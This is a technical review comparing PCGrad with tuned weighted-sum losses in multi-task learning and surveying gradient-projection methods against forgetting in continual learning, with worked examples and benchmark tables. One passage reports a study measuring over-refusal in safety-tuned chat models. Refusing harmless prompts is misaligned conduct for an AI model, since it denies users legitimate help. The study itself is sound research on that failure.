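Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) varied the loss weights in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained models to translate from English into two languages at once, and kept the models small so that the languages would compete for capacity. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine loss weightings and six learning rates. The best of these trace out a Pareto front, the set of results where one task can improve only if the other gets worse. They trained PCGrad with the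 same six learning rates, batch size and number of steps.

For French with Chinese and French with German, PCGrad was on the front, so its compromise between the languages was different but no better. Xin and colleagues also plotted the weights that PCGrad implied during training, and in most runs they hardly moved, so any advantage from changing the weights had little chance to appear.

PCGrad did worse on French with Romanian. French had 41 million training examples and Romanian only 610,000, so the model risked overfitting to Romanian. A mixture of about 30 to 70 gave the best test loss on both languages. PCGrad and the other specialised methods stayed near equal weights and generalised significantly worse.

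On CityScapes, weighted sums beat all the specialised methods. The object-labelling loss was about ten times as large as the depth loss, and most of the best weighted sums gave object labelling less than a fifth of the total weight. Kurin and colleagues, by contrast, did well with equal weights on the same data despite the same imbalance, perhaps because they used different networks and regularisation. PCGrad did not clearly beat the weighted sum in either study.

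Xin and colleagues also collected published CelebA results. PCGrad's error ranged from 8.69% to 10.01% across five studies, including their own. Four of those studies also ran a plain or weighted sum of the losses, and its error was always within 0.12 points of PCGrad's. PCGrad's original 0.26-point lead over MGDA on this dataset is small compared with the 1.32-point spread in PCGrad's results across studies.

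Tuning explains some of that disagreement. When Xin and colleagues simulated searches over only three learning rates, the choice of the three values changed the best result six to seven times as much as the random seed did. A gain can therefore appear consistently across several seeds even though it came from a lucky choice of learning rates.

In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) automated the search for loss weights. They trained 12 networks in parallel with different loss weights. Every few epochs, they replaced the worst networks with copies of the best ones and slightly changed the copies' loss weights. They then retrained one network from scratch with the best-performing loss weights. They tried three learning rates for every method, including PCGrad.

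| Study | Data | Equal weights | Tuned weights | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurin and colleagues | MultiMNIST | 94.76% | – | 94.79% |
| Kurin and colleagues | CelebA, 40 attributes | 90.90% | – | 90.93% |
| Royer and colleagues | CelebA, 8 groups of attributes | 91.23% | 91.28% | 91.18% |
| Royer and colleagues | DomainNet, small network | 46.78% | 48.01% | 42.78% |

All figures are accuracies. The task in DomainNet is to recognize the same 345 kinds of object in six styles of image, such as photographs, sketches and clip art. PCGrad's deficit there is large, but Royer and colleagues point out that such methods were not designed for one task in several styles. They also doubt whether CelebA can distinguish the methods, because the differences on it are so small.

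### Does gradient surgery make conflict rarer?

Yu and colleagues suggested that PCGrad makes a network share more of what it learns across tasks. If so, the task gradients should conflict less often as training goes on. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RECON* on four image datasets, computing the cosine between each pair of task gradients at every iteration, before any projection. They compared ordinary joint training with PCGrad, CAGrad, MGDA and GradDrop, which randomly drops parts of gradients whose signs disagree. The other four methods reduced the number of conflicts only slightly in some cases and increased it in others.

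PCGrad adjusts each update without changing the losses, so the same conflict between tasks can return at the next step. It therefore doesn't guarantee fewer conflicts, but the result is still evidence against the idea that these adjustments gradually bring the tasks into agreement.

Shi and colleagues proposed changing the network instead. Their method, Recon, finds the shared layers where gradients conflict most often, gives each task its own copy of those layers, and retrains from scratch. On CelebA, Recon cut the error of ordinary joint training from 8.33% to 8.22% and that of PCGrad from 8.64% to 8.36%, while the model grew from 43 to 68 megabytes. On a two-task dataset of overlaid digits and clothing items, the model grew by less than 2%, and PCGrad with Recon beat joint training with Recon, with accuracies of 98.30% and 89.77% on the two tasks compared with 98.13% and 89.26%. It may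 therefore sometimes help to remove the worst conflicts by changing the architecture and then use projection on those that remain.

It is also unclear how much the number of conflicts matters. Royer and colleagues found that conflicts often became more frequent towards the end of training while the loss kept falling. On CelebA this happened both with and without PCGrad, and it didn't harm the final model. The number of conflicts also depended much more on the learning rate than on network size, so a high rate of conflict may reflect the training settings as much as the tasks.

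### What fixed weights cannot reach

A good theoretical objection to relying on weighted sums is that they find only the convex parts of a Pareto front (*Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, 2019). For example, suppose a network can reach only three pairs of losses: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third is a sensible compromise, and neither of the others is better on both tasks, but no choice of weights selects it. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted loss is always 0.6, while one of the other two always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less. Xin and colleagues show that suitable weights reach every point on the front if all the losses are convex, but the losses of neural networks are not.

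Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that such gaps occur in a very simple network with two linear layers, where each task is to predict a number. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best possible loss, whatever the weights. If it has fewer, the tasks compete. The achievable results then form several curved surfaces, and a balanced compromise can lie where two of these surfaces meet. Minimising a weighted sum leads away from there along one surface or the other, towards results that favour some of the tasks.

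For a shared layer with a single unit, fixed weights can reach the whole Pareto front if and only if the signs of the tasks' best predictions can be chosen so that no two are negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks but rarely with many. If the predictions are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the probability that such a choice exists shrinks exponentially with the square of the number of tasks.

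Hu and colleagues then tested three tasks from a robot-arm dataset, again with one shared unit. They trained models with 100,000 random weightings. These models tended to do well on only one or two tasks, and none reached a large region of balanced compromises. MGDA and a faster variant both found solutions in that region.

This shows that a gradient method can reach places where fixed weights can't, which answers the strongest version of the sceptics' case. It is weaker support for PCGrad, which Hu and colleagues didn't test. PCGrad can stop in such a valley, but nothing in the algorithm steers it there. Hu and colleagues also expect that no single method will overcome the problem everywhere, and they state that they don't mean to refute the experiments of Xin and colleagues. Royer and colleagues saw no sign of the problem in their own experiments.

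Hu and colleagues keep weighted sums but propose training two networks with different loss weights and choosing between them at random for each input. In the example, choosing with equal probability between networks with losses (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives average losses of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the missing compromise. This requires a second network, and each answer still comes from a network that is bad at one of the tasks.

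### Many tasks and reinforcement learning

Another, more practical reply is that PCGrad needs no weights. Trying nine values for the ratio between two weights takes nine runs, but eight tasks have seven such ratios, and trying every combination would take about 4.8 million runs. Somebody with 40 tasks may accept a slower run to avoid the search.

How persuasive this is depends on whether equal weights are good enough. In *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning*, Peché, Tsishurou and colleagues (2026) used 2.18 million battles from the game World of Tanks to train a network on ten prediction tasks, such as whether a vehicle would survive and how far it would move. On the yes-or-no tasks, PCGrad averaged 0.8044 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Equal weights scored 0.8030 with about a third of the training time. PCGrad was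 also slightly better on the numerical tasks. The researchers used three random seeds, ran no significance tests, and advise caution about differences this small.

If equal weights are not good enough, searching for better ones can take less compute than a full grid search. Royer and colleagues needed 12 parallel runs and found that the ranking of weights changed little with model size, so the search can use a smaller network. PCGrad has no weights to set, which is also a limitation, because a user who cares more about one task can't adjust it to favour that task. In the translation experiments, PCGrad was the best of three specialised methods for some priorities between French and Chinese, but behind MGDA for others.

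PCGrad's most impressive results came from reinforcement learning, which Xin and colleagues left out. Kurin and colleagues included it, using the same simulated robot tasks as Yu and colleagues. For every method, they enlarged the store of past experience that the network learns from, penalised large parameters, and rescaled each task's rewards by their spread. They tuned the penalty separately for each method. On the ten-task set, the plain sum then performed about as well as PCGrad, whereas it had been far behind in Liu and colleagues' earlier runs. On the 50-task set, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher.

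Kurin and colleagues believe the original baseline was weak because it lacked reward normalisation. They suspect that PCGrad helps partly by evening out differences in the scale of the tasks' returns, which simpler methods can also do. This is still a guess, but it would explain why PCGrad's gains were much larger on robot tasks than on image tasks.

### Joint training of language models

Developers of language models usually weight tasks by showing the model more examples of one than of another. Li, Xu and colleagues proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024) that this is equivalent to multiplying the losses by weights if every step uses all the data. With random batches, the two methods still give the same average gradient, but showing more examples makes the gradients less noisy. In a model translating English into Czech and Romanian, the variance of the gradient's length was 0.62 with extra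 Romanian examples and 2.25 with a heavier Romanian loss. The extra examples sped up learning but increased the risk of overfitting the language with less data. The performance of a weighted-sum baseline can therefore depend on whether the experimenter adds examples or multiplies the losses.

Li and colleagues also show that changing the weights during training can help without measuring conflict. Their method, Cooldown, samples the small languages much more often in the first half of training and then returns to their natural share. In translation from English into eight languages, this raised the BLEU score by 3.1 points for the small languages and lowered it by 0.2 for the large ones, compared with using the natural share throughout. So if PCGrad beats fixed weights somewhere, it should also have to beat a simple schedule before we attribute the gain to how it handles conflict.

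After pre-training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on several kinds of problem at once. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that some tasks then produce much larger gradients than others, which biases the updates towards those tasks. Greater learning gains did not justify this bias, since the tasks with large gradients often improved no more than those with small gradients, and sometimes much less. Neither the rewards nor the advantages (how much better an answer scores than expected) explained the imbalance. Wu and colleagues warn against simply mixing datasets and call for work on gradient-level corrections.

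PCGrad is not obviously the right correction for an imbalance in gradient size, because it acts only when gradients conflict, whatever their sizes. If one gradient is ten times as long as another and they are at right angles, PCGrad changes nothing. At a cosine of −0.1, it gives the short gradient a weight of 2 and the long one a weight of 1.01, so the long one still contributes about five times as much. Rescaling the gradients or changing the mixture addresses the imbalance more directly. When a model learns one task from several rewards, such as helpfulness and brevity, each reward has its own gradient, and PCGrad again returns a weighted sum of them.

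### Why sequential training is a different question

For joint supervised training, the evidence favours starting with a weighted sum of the losses and tuning the learning rate, regularisation and, if the tasks are badly unbalanced, the weights. A new gradient method should have to beat this baseline. The evidence is less complete for reinforcement learning, and for language models it comes partly from translation experiments with small networks.

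A weighted sum needs every task's loss, but in sequential training the trainer can't compute the old task's loss once its data are gone. If the trainer keeps a sample of the old data, projection again amounts to a changing weight on the old loss, and replay with a tuned weight is the natural method to compare it with. But some methods keep only a set of protected directions from the earlier task. They remove each update's component along those directions, which is not equivalent to reweighting any loss the trainer can still compute.

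Joint training also has a different aim, which is to find a good compromise between tasks that are all still improving. In sequential training, the old task has already reached a good result, and the main requirement is that its loss should not rise while the model learns the new task. A method that only finds another point on the same Pareto front adds little to joint training, but in sequential training a point near the old task's end of the front may be exactly what the user wants.

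## How can a task be protected after its training has ended?

When two tasks' gradients conflict, PCGrad projects both. In sequential training, only the new task's gradient can be projected, and a method has to keep something from the old task to identify updates that would harm it. GEM keeps examples, and A-GEM condenses such examples into one average gradient. Orthogonal Gradient Descent keeps gradients of the network's outputs, and Gradient Projection Memory keeps directions in the inputs to each layer. This choice affects how well the network retains the old task and how much it can still change to learn new ones.

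### GEM: one inequality per old task

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017, saves some examples from every task. While the network trains on task $t$, GEM computes the new gradient $g$ and, for each earlier task $k$, a reference gradient $g_k$ from that task's saved examples. If no inner product $g \cdot g_k$ is negative, the step goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise GEM replaces $g$ with the closest vector that conflicts with none of the old tasks:

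$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g - \tilde g\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g \cdot g_k \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k < t.$$

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it has a squared objective and linear constraints. It has one unknown per network parameter, which was 1.1 million in one of the experiments. But the solution always has the form

$$\tilde g = g + \sum_{k<t} v_k\, g_k, \qquad v_k \ge 0,$$

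so GEM only needs to find one weight per old task. The right weights are the ones that make $\tilde g$ as short as possible.

GEM handles all the constraints at once, which avoids PCGrad's problem with three tasks. In the earlier three-task example with a small extra slope in a third parameter, let $(1, 0, 0.1)$ be the new gradient and $(-1, 1, 0.1)$ and $(0, -1, 0.1)$ the old ones. GEM adds the old gradients to the new one with weights of about 0.94 and 0.91, which gives an update of about $(0.06, 0.03, 0.29)$. To first order, a step against this vector lowers the new loss and leaves both old losses unchanged. Without the extra slope, GEM correctly makes no update.

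The constraints are inequalities, so they allow an old loss to fall but not rise. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato chose inequalities because holding the old predictions fixed would prevent later learning from improving them. In their experiments, they also added 0.5 to every weight $v_k$ to favour updates that help old tasks. As a result, whenever GEM projects, it also trains on the saved examples, with a weight of at least 0.5 for each old task. Some of its improvement on old tasks may come from this replay.

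On the 20 rotated-digit tasks, GEM reached 89% after five passes over each task, the same as joint training and well above the 43% from ordinary sequential training. Its backward transfer was −2 points. With a single pass it reached 86%, and accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of 5 points during training on later ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also split the 100 object classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes. GEM ended at 67.8% with a backward transfer of +0.4 points, compared with 46.3% and −12.3 points for ordinary sequential training.

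The memory in these experiments was large, holding 5,120 examples, about a quarter of the digit data and a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, cutting the memory to 200 examples lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 48.7%.

### A-GEM: one average reference gradient

GEM needs a gradient for every old task at every step. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, reduced these to one. Averaged GEM (A-GEM) draws a random batch from the saved examples of all old tasks together and computes a single reference gradient, $g_{\text{ref}}$. Only one constraint remains, $\tilde g \cdot g_{\text{ref}} \ge 0$. If $g$ violates it, the closest permitted vector is its projection:

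$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}.$$

A-GEM applies PCGrad's projection to only one of the two gradients, so it again amounts to a changing weight on the old loss. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) likewise treats A-GEM as a rule for setting importance weights.

Averaging the old tasks' gradients can hide harm to a single task. Suppose two old tasks have the gradients $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and the new gradient is $(1, 0)$. The average of the old gradients is $(1.5, 0.5)$, which has a positive dot product with the new gradient, so A-GEM changes nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first old loss falls by 0.4 and the second rises by 0.1. GEM would detect the conflict with the second task and change the update to $(0.5, 0.5)$.

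Chaudhry and colleagues measured this effect on the old task whose accuracy fell most. On the saved CIFAR-100 examples, accuracy fell by 5 points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM. On test images, it fell by 14 points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM. GEM's stricter constraints protected the saved examples much better, but very little of that protection carried over to images outside the memory.

GEM's strictness also has a disadvantage. With many old tasks, almost every step violates some constraint, so GEM may alter a step that would have lowered the average old loss. The two methods had similar average accuracy in a test with one pass over each task:

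| Method | Permuted digits: accuracy | Permuted digits: forgetting | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 47.9% | 51 points | 42.9% | 25 points |
| GEM | 89.5% | 6 points | 61.2% | 6 points |
| A-GEM | 89.1% | 6 points | 62.3% | 7 points |
| Joint training | 95.3% | – | 68.3% | – |

In permuted digits, each task scrambles the pixels of every image with its own fixed pattern. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best earlier accuracy. A-GEM trained about 7 times faster than GEM on the digits and 12 times faster on CIFAR-100. Chaudhry and colleagues also tried checking one randomly chosen old task at each step, but this reached only 56.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the average over old tasks seems to summarize them better than a single random task does.

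### Orthogonal Gradient Descent: protecting outputs

The gradient of a loss is a poor guide to what needs protecting once a network has learned a task well. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, explain why. For a classifier, the chain rule gives the loss gradient on one example as

$$\nabla L = \sum_j (a_j - y_j)\,\nabla f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the network's raw output for class $j$, $a_j$ is the probability it assigns to that class, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the probabilities are almost right, the factors $a_j - y_j$ are close to zero, and so is the gradient. The output gradients $\nabla f_j$ don't contain these factors, so they still show which updates would change the answer.

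Suppose a model with two weights and one output, $w \cdot x$, is trained on half the squared error and fits an old input, $(1, 1)$, exactly. The gradient of the old loss is the error times $(1, 1)$, which is zero, so GEM would permit any step. If the new task's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the learning rate is 0.1, the step changes the old output by −0.1 and raises the old loss from 0 to 0.005. The gradient of the old output, however, is $(1, 1)$ whatever the error. Removing that direction from the new gradient gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, and a step in the opposite direction to this projected gradient leaves the old output unchanged.

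GEM can partly correct for this problem because it recomputes its reference gradients at every step. Once an old loss has begun to rise, its gradient is no longer zero and the constraint takes effect, but by then the network has already forgotten a little.

Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) works as follows.

1. When a task ends, compute the output gradients on a sample of its examples.
2. Make them orthogonal with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector its components along the vectors already in storage. Call the results $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ and store them.
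3. During later tasks, remove from each new gradient its component along every stored vector:

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_i \frac{g \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}\, v_i.$$

A small enough step still lowers the new loss unless the projection has removed everything.

OGD imposes equality constraints, whereas GEM imposes inequalities. OGD removes any component of the gradient that would change an old output, whether it would raise or lower it. This is sensible for an example that the network already fits, because a change in either direction would introduce an error. If the network still gets an example wrong, however, OGD also preserves that error, whereas GEM would let a later task correct it.

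A complete version would store a gradient for every class on every old example. Farajtabar and colleagues stored only the gradient for the correct class, on 200 examples per task. Each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, so even their small digit network, with about 89,000 weights, required storing roughly 18 million numbers per task. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) describes storing the full set of gradients as prohibitive in deep learning.

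OGD also depends on an assumption about how the network behaves. It computes the stored gradients at the end of the old task and can't update them later because the old data are gone. They remain correct only if the outputs keep responding to the parameters in the same way. Suppose the network is exactly linear in its parameters around the point $w_0$:

$$f(x; w) = f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

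Orthogonal gradient descent makes every later update orthogonal to $\nabla f(x; w_0)$, the gradient of the network's output on a stored example $x$ at weights $w_0$. The sum of the updates is then orthogonal to it too, so if the network is linear in its weights, its output on $x$ never changes. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved a version of this for the neural tangent kernel regime, the near-linear behaviour that networks approach as they become infinitely wide. In that regime, the outputs on all stored examples stay the same through any number of later tasks. Protecting all the old training data this way requires unlimited memory.

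Networks of ordinary width are only roughly linear in their weights, and only for small changes to them. Abbana Bennani and colleagues found that, in networks that are not heavily overparameterized, OGD forgets more when the output gradients change during training. Farajtabar and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and reported that larger rates can make OGD worse than A-GEM.

The experiments used sequences of five digit tasks. When each task was to tell two digits apart, OGD ended with 98.6% accuracy on the first task, compared with 92.9% for A-GEM and 88.2% for ordinary sequential training. A-GEM's average over the five tasks was 93.5%, slightly below the 94.3% for ordinary training. These tasks are easy, so the old loss gradients are probably very small, which would explain why A-GEM did badly. On the harder permuted-digit tasks, A-GEM ended with 85.5% accuracy on the first task,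 compared with 79.5% for OGD and 60.6% for ordinary training.

### Gradient Projection Memory: protecting the inputs to each layer

OGD treats the network as a single function of all its parameters. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, look inside it, one layer at a time. A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only by multiplying input $x_j$ and adding the result to output $i$. If $\delta_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to output $i$, the slope with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i x_j$. The whole gradient is therefore

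$$\nabla_W L = \delta\, x^\top,$$

and each of its rows is a multiple of the input. For a batch, the gradients of the examples add up, so each row is a combination of the inputs in the batch. In other words, the gradient lies in the span of the layer's inputs.

Now suppose that every row of an update $\Delta W$ is orthogonal to an old input $x_{\text{old}}$. Then $\Delta W\, x_{\text{old}} = 0$, and

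$$(W + \Delta W)\, x_{\text{old}} = W x_{\text{old}}.$$

If a layer's update is orthogonal to its inputs from the old task, its output for those inputs doesn't change. The next layer then receives the same inputs as before, so if its update is also orthogonal to them, its output doesn't change either. If this holds for every layer, the whole network gives the same answers on those inputs as before.

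If the old input is again $(1, 1)$ and the new task's gradient has the row $(1, 0)$, projection turns the row into $(0.5, -0.5)$. The dot product of the projected row with the old input is 0. Its dot product with the new task's input, $(1, 0)$, is 0.5, compared with 1 for the original row. The new task can still learn, but each step changes its output by half as much.

For a single linear layer with one output, this is the same calculation as OGD's, because the output gradient is the input itself. In a deep network, the advantage of the layer-by-layer version is that its argument doesn't use the first-order rule, so it holds for steps of any length, as long as the optimizer keeps each update orthogonal to the old inputs. Saha and colleagues used plain gradient descent, gave the network no bias terms, and froze its normalisation parameters after the first task.

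The remaining problem is which directions to protect. A few hundred inputs to a layer of 100 units will usually span the entire space, and protecting all of it would leave nothing to train. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) therefore keeps only the directions in which the old inputs are large. When a task ends, GPM passes a sample of 100 to 300 examples through the network and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $R$. Singular value decomposition finds a set of orthogonal directions and a singular value $\sigma_i$ for each. The first direction captures as much of the inputs' total squared length as any single direction can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The amounts are $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2, \ldots$, and GPM keeps the smallest number of directions, $k$, for which

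$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2 \;\ge\; \epsilon \sum_i \sigma_i^2.$$

For example, if the squared singular values are 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5, a threshold $\epsilon$ of 0.95 keeps two directions and a threshold of 0.99 keeps three. With the kept directions as the columns of a matrix $M$, the projected gradient is

$$\nabla_W L - (\nabla_W L)\, M M^\top.$$

After each later task, GPM measures how much of that task's inputs the protected subspace already covers, then adds only enough new directions to reach the threshold. Tasks with similar inputs can therefore share directions.

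With a threshold below 1, old outputs can still change a little. Saha and colleagues used values between 0.95 and 1. When they raised the threshold on CIFAR-100, old outputs changed less, forgetting fell and average accuracy rose. A threshold very close to 1 can leave too little room to learn the new task.

GPM needs no examples from a task once training on it has ended. Each vector it stores is only as long as one layer's input, so it used about 400 times less memory than OGD on permuted digits.

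### The free directions run out

Each task adds directions to the protected subspace, and GPM never removes any. Saha and colleagues counted them in one run on ten permuted-digit tasks, using a network with three layers of weights:

| After task | First layer (of 784) | Second layer (of 100) | Third layer (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 60 | 41 |
| 2 | 152 | 82 | 60 |
| 4 | 283 | 97 | 78 |
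| 6 | 390 | 100 | 84 |
| 10 | 543 | 100 | 88 |

By the end of the sixth task, all 100 directions in the second layer were in use, so its weights could no longer change. The network had to learn the last four tasks by changing its first and third layers, and its average accuracy over all ten tasks still reached 93.9%. A network can therefore keep learning when one layer is full, but it can't learn anything new once every layer is full.

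Less similar tasks use up the space faster. When Saha and colleagues trained a network on five different image datasets in turn, protected directions filled 78% of the available space after the fifth dataset. They conclude that a network of fixed size could not learn hundreds of such tasks in this way.

OGD uses up the space of possible updates much more slowly than GPM. When GPM protects one input direction in a layer with 100 output units, it fixes the response of all 100 units to that direction, which removes 100 dimensions from the space. After the first permuted-digit task, GPM had removed about 14,500 of the network's 89,400 dimensions, or 16%. OGD's 200 stored gradients remove at most 200. GPM's guarantee is stronger because it holds every layer's outputs fixed, while OGD protects only the final output. GEM's inequalities restrict updates even less, because they remove at most one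 direction per old task from an update, and none when there is no conflict.

### TRGP: reusing the protected weights

Strict projection can block a new task even when unprotected space remains. *TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the second task has the same labels as the first but every input has the opposite sign. The inputs of both tasks span the same subspace, so the new gradient lies entirely inside the protected subspace. Projection reduces it to zero and the network learns nothing, even though reversing the sign of the weights would solve the new task. If the two tasks had orthogonal inputs, projection would remove nothing. Strict projection can therefore restrict learning most on closely related tasks, which also have the most to gain from what the network already knows.

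Trust region gradient projection (TRGP) keeps the old weights protected but lets a new task use them in a different way. Before training, it computes the new task's gradient on one batch and measures, in each layer, what share of its length lies in each old task's subspace. Old tasks above a threshold are candidates for the "trust region", and TRGP picks the one or two with the largest share. For each of these, it learns a small square matrix $Q$ that rescales and mixes the protected part of the weights. If the columns of $B$ are the old task's directions, the new task runs on the weights

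$$W_{\text{eff}} = W + \left(W B Q B^\top - W B B^\top\right),$$

with one such correction for each selected task. TRGP still updates $W$ itself only in directions orthogonal to all the old inputs. In the example with reversed signs, $Q = -1$ in every protected direction solves the new task, and the first task keeps using the original $W$.

TRGP seems to select tasks that are actually similar. In the sequence of five image datasets, clothing classification came after photographs, handwritten digits, house numbers and letters, and TRGP matched it with the digits or the letters in almost every layer. On CIFAR-100, selecting related tasks separately for each layer gave 74.5% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a single selection for the whole network.

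TRGP gains this freedom by adding parameters for each task, so it doesn't recover any of the space that old tasks occupy. The network also has to know which task an input belongs to so that it can use the right matrix.

### Comparison with replay

Saha and colleagues reran several earlier methods alongside GPM. Lin and colleagues later tested TRGP on the same benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy at the end of training, with backward transfer in percentage points in brackets.

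| Method | Permuted digits, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | miniImageNet, 20 tasks | Five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGD | 82.6% (−14) | – | – | – |
| GEM | 83.4% (−15) | – | – | – |
| A-GEM | 83.6% (−14) | 64.0% (−15) | 57.2% (−12) | 84.0% (−12) |
| Replay | 87.2% (−11) | 71.7% (−6) | 58.9% (−7) | 88.3% (−4) |
| GPM | 93.9% (−3) | 72.5% (0) | 60.4% (0) | 91.2% (−1) |
| TRGP | 96.3% (−0.8) | 74.5% (−0.9) | 61.8% (−0.5) | 93.6% (−0.04) |
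| Joint training | 96.7% | 79.6% | 69.5% | 91.5% |

Replay beat A-GEM on all four benchmarks with a memory of the same size. A-GEM uses the saved examples only when the gradients conflict, while replay trains on them throughout. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had avoided training directly on the saved examples because they expected the network to overfit them. These results suggest that overfitting was less of a problem than they feared.

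GPM did better than replay in every test, though on CIFAR-100 the gap was less than one point. Its largest lead was on permuted digits. When Saha and colleagues increased training there from one pass over each task's data to five, GPM's accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.9%. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.4% for GEM and from 85.2% to 82.6% for OGD, and it also fell for A-GEM and replay. GPM's protection doesn't depend on the network's weights staying close to their values at the end of the old task, which may be why longer training didn't hurt it.

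TRGP had the best accuracy of the sequential methods on every benchmark. It even beat joint training on the five datasets, where most of its gain over GPM came from the harder ones. Lin and colleagues list GPM's backward transfer as −0.9 on CIFAR-100 and −0.7 on miniImageNet, so the zeros for GPM don't mean that TRGP forgot more. On permuted digits, GPM didn't use information about which task an image came from, but TRGP's task-specific matrices require it, so TRGP's lead there may partly reflect this extra information.

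On the other three benchmarks, every task had its own output layer, and the network was told which one to use. Saha and colleagues also tried a harder test, in which a network learned the ten digits one at a time and then had to choose among all of them. GPM reached 70.7% accuracy, with a backward transfer of −26 points. An earlier method that replays artificially generated examples had reached 81.8%, with a backward transfer of −15 points. Saha and colleagues believe some replay is unavoidable in this setting and suggest combining a small amount of it with GPM.

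## Why can a model forget even when every update is projected?

Projection guarantees only that a very small step leaves certain losses unchanged. Real steps are longer, the optimizer often alters them after the projection, and the reference data cover only a small part of what the model can do. Some of these problems have exact fixes, and others can be reduced. But no method can guarantee that the model keeps an ability that is missing from both the reference data and the protected directions.

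### Curvature

The first-order rule is the first term of a longer expansion. If the parameters change by $\Delta$, the old task's loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx g_{\text{old}}\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of the rates at which each slope changes as each parameter moves. Projecting against $g_{\text{old}}$ makes the first term zero but does not constrain the second. Since $g_{\text{old}}$ is close to zero for a well-learned task, *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) treats forgetting as a second-order effect.

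Suppose the old task's loss is $50x^2$ and the model's single parameter starts at the minimum, $x = 0$. The new task's gradient is always −1 and the learning rate is 0.01. The old task's gradient, $100x$, is zero at the start, so projection leaves the first step unchanged. That step moves $x$ to 0.01, where the old loss is 0.005. If the method then recomputes the reference gradient, it gets 1, which conflicts with the new gradient, and projection removes the whole of the next step. If it keeps the original reference gradient of zero, projection never changes an update, and after 100 steps $x$ is 1 and the old loss is 50.

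With $K$ steps between refreshes, the old loss in this example reaches $0.005K^2$ before projection stops the new task. That is 0.125 for 5 steps and 4.5 for 30. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) refresh every 5 steps for preference optimisation and every 30 for supervised fine-tuning. They say that their constraint holds "up to refresh lag and stochastic gradient noise". In their tests, a reference that was never refreshed lost most of its benefit on factual questions.

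Even if the reference gradient is recomputed at every step, the old loss can still rise slightly. If the old loss is a bowl, $50(x^2 + y^2)$, a step of length 0.01 at right angles to the current gradient raises it by 0.005, because the bowl curves upward. A hundred such steps add 0.5, a hundredth of the increase caused by the stale reference.

Refreshing the protected directions can also weaken protection. *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) protects the strongest directions of the pretrained weight matrices instead of those of gradients. If the method recomputes these directions from weights that have already drifted, a direction it protected at the start can become partly unprotected.

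There is good evidence that the second-order term matters in real networks. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks on one task and then another without protection against forgetting. The first-order approximation explained little of the rise in the first task's loss and sometimes predicted a fall. The second-order approximation accounted for the early rise, though not all of the forgetting.

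First-order predictions show a similar weakness in language models. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tested three chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It took one step against the average gradient of 200 harmful prompts and measured how much this increased each model's preference for refusing harmless prompts that sound harmful. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.24 to 0.37. Zhang and Tang's correlation of 0.84 came from a different model and measure, so the rule's accuracy seems to vary a lot.

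Peng and colleagues also found that the old loss curves far more along new-task updates than along random steps. Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in 999 others. The average curvature along a random step is 0.1, while the curvature along the sharp direction is 1,000 times as much. The measured ratio between new-task updates and random steps was also around 1,000, even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. They argue that training on the old task leaves weight matrices with only a few strong directions. Both the old loss's sharp directions and the new task's gradients depend on those matrices, which pushes them into the same small subspace. The proof covers only linear networks and the first step on the new task.

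### Approximate protection

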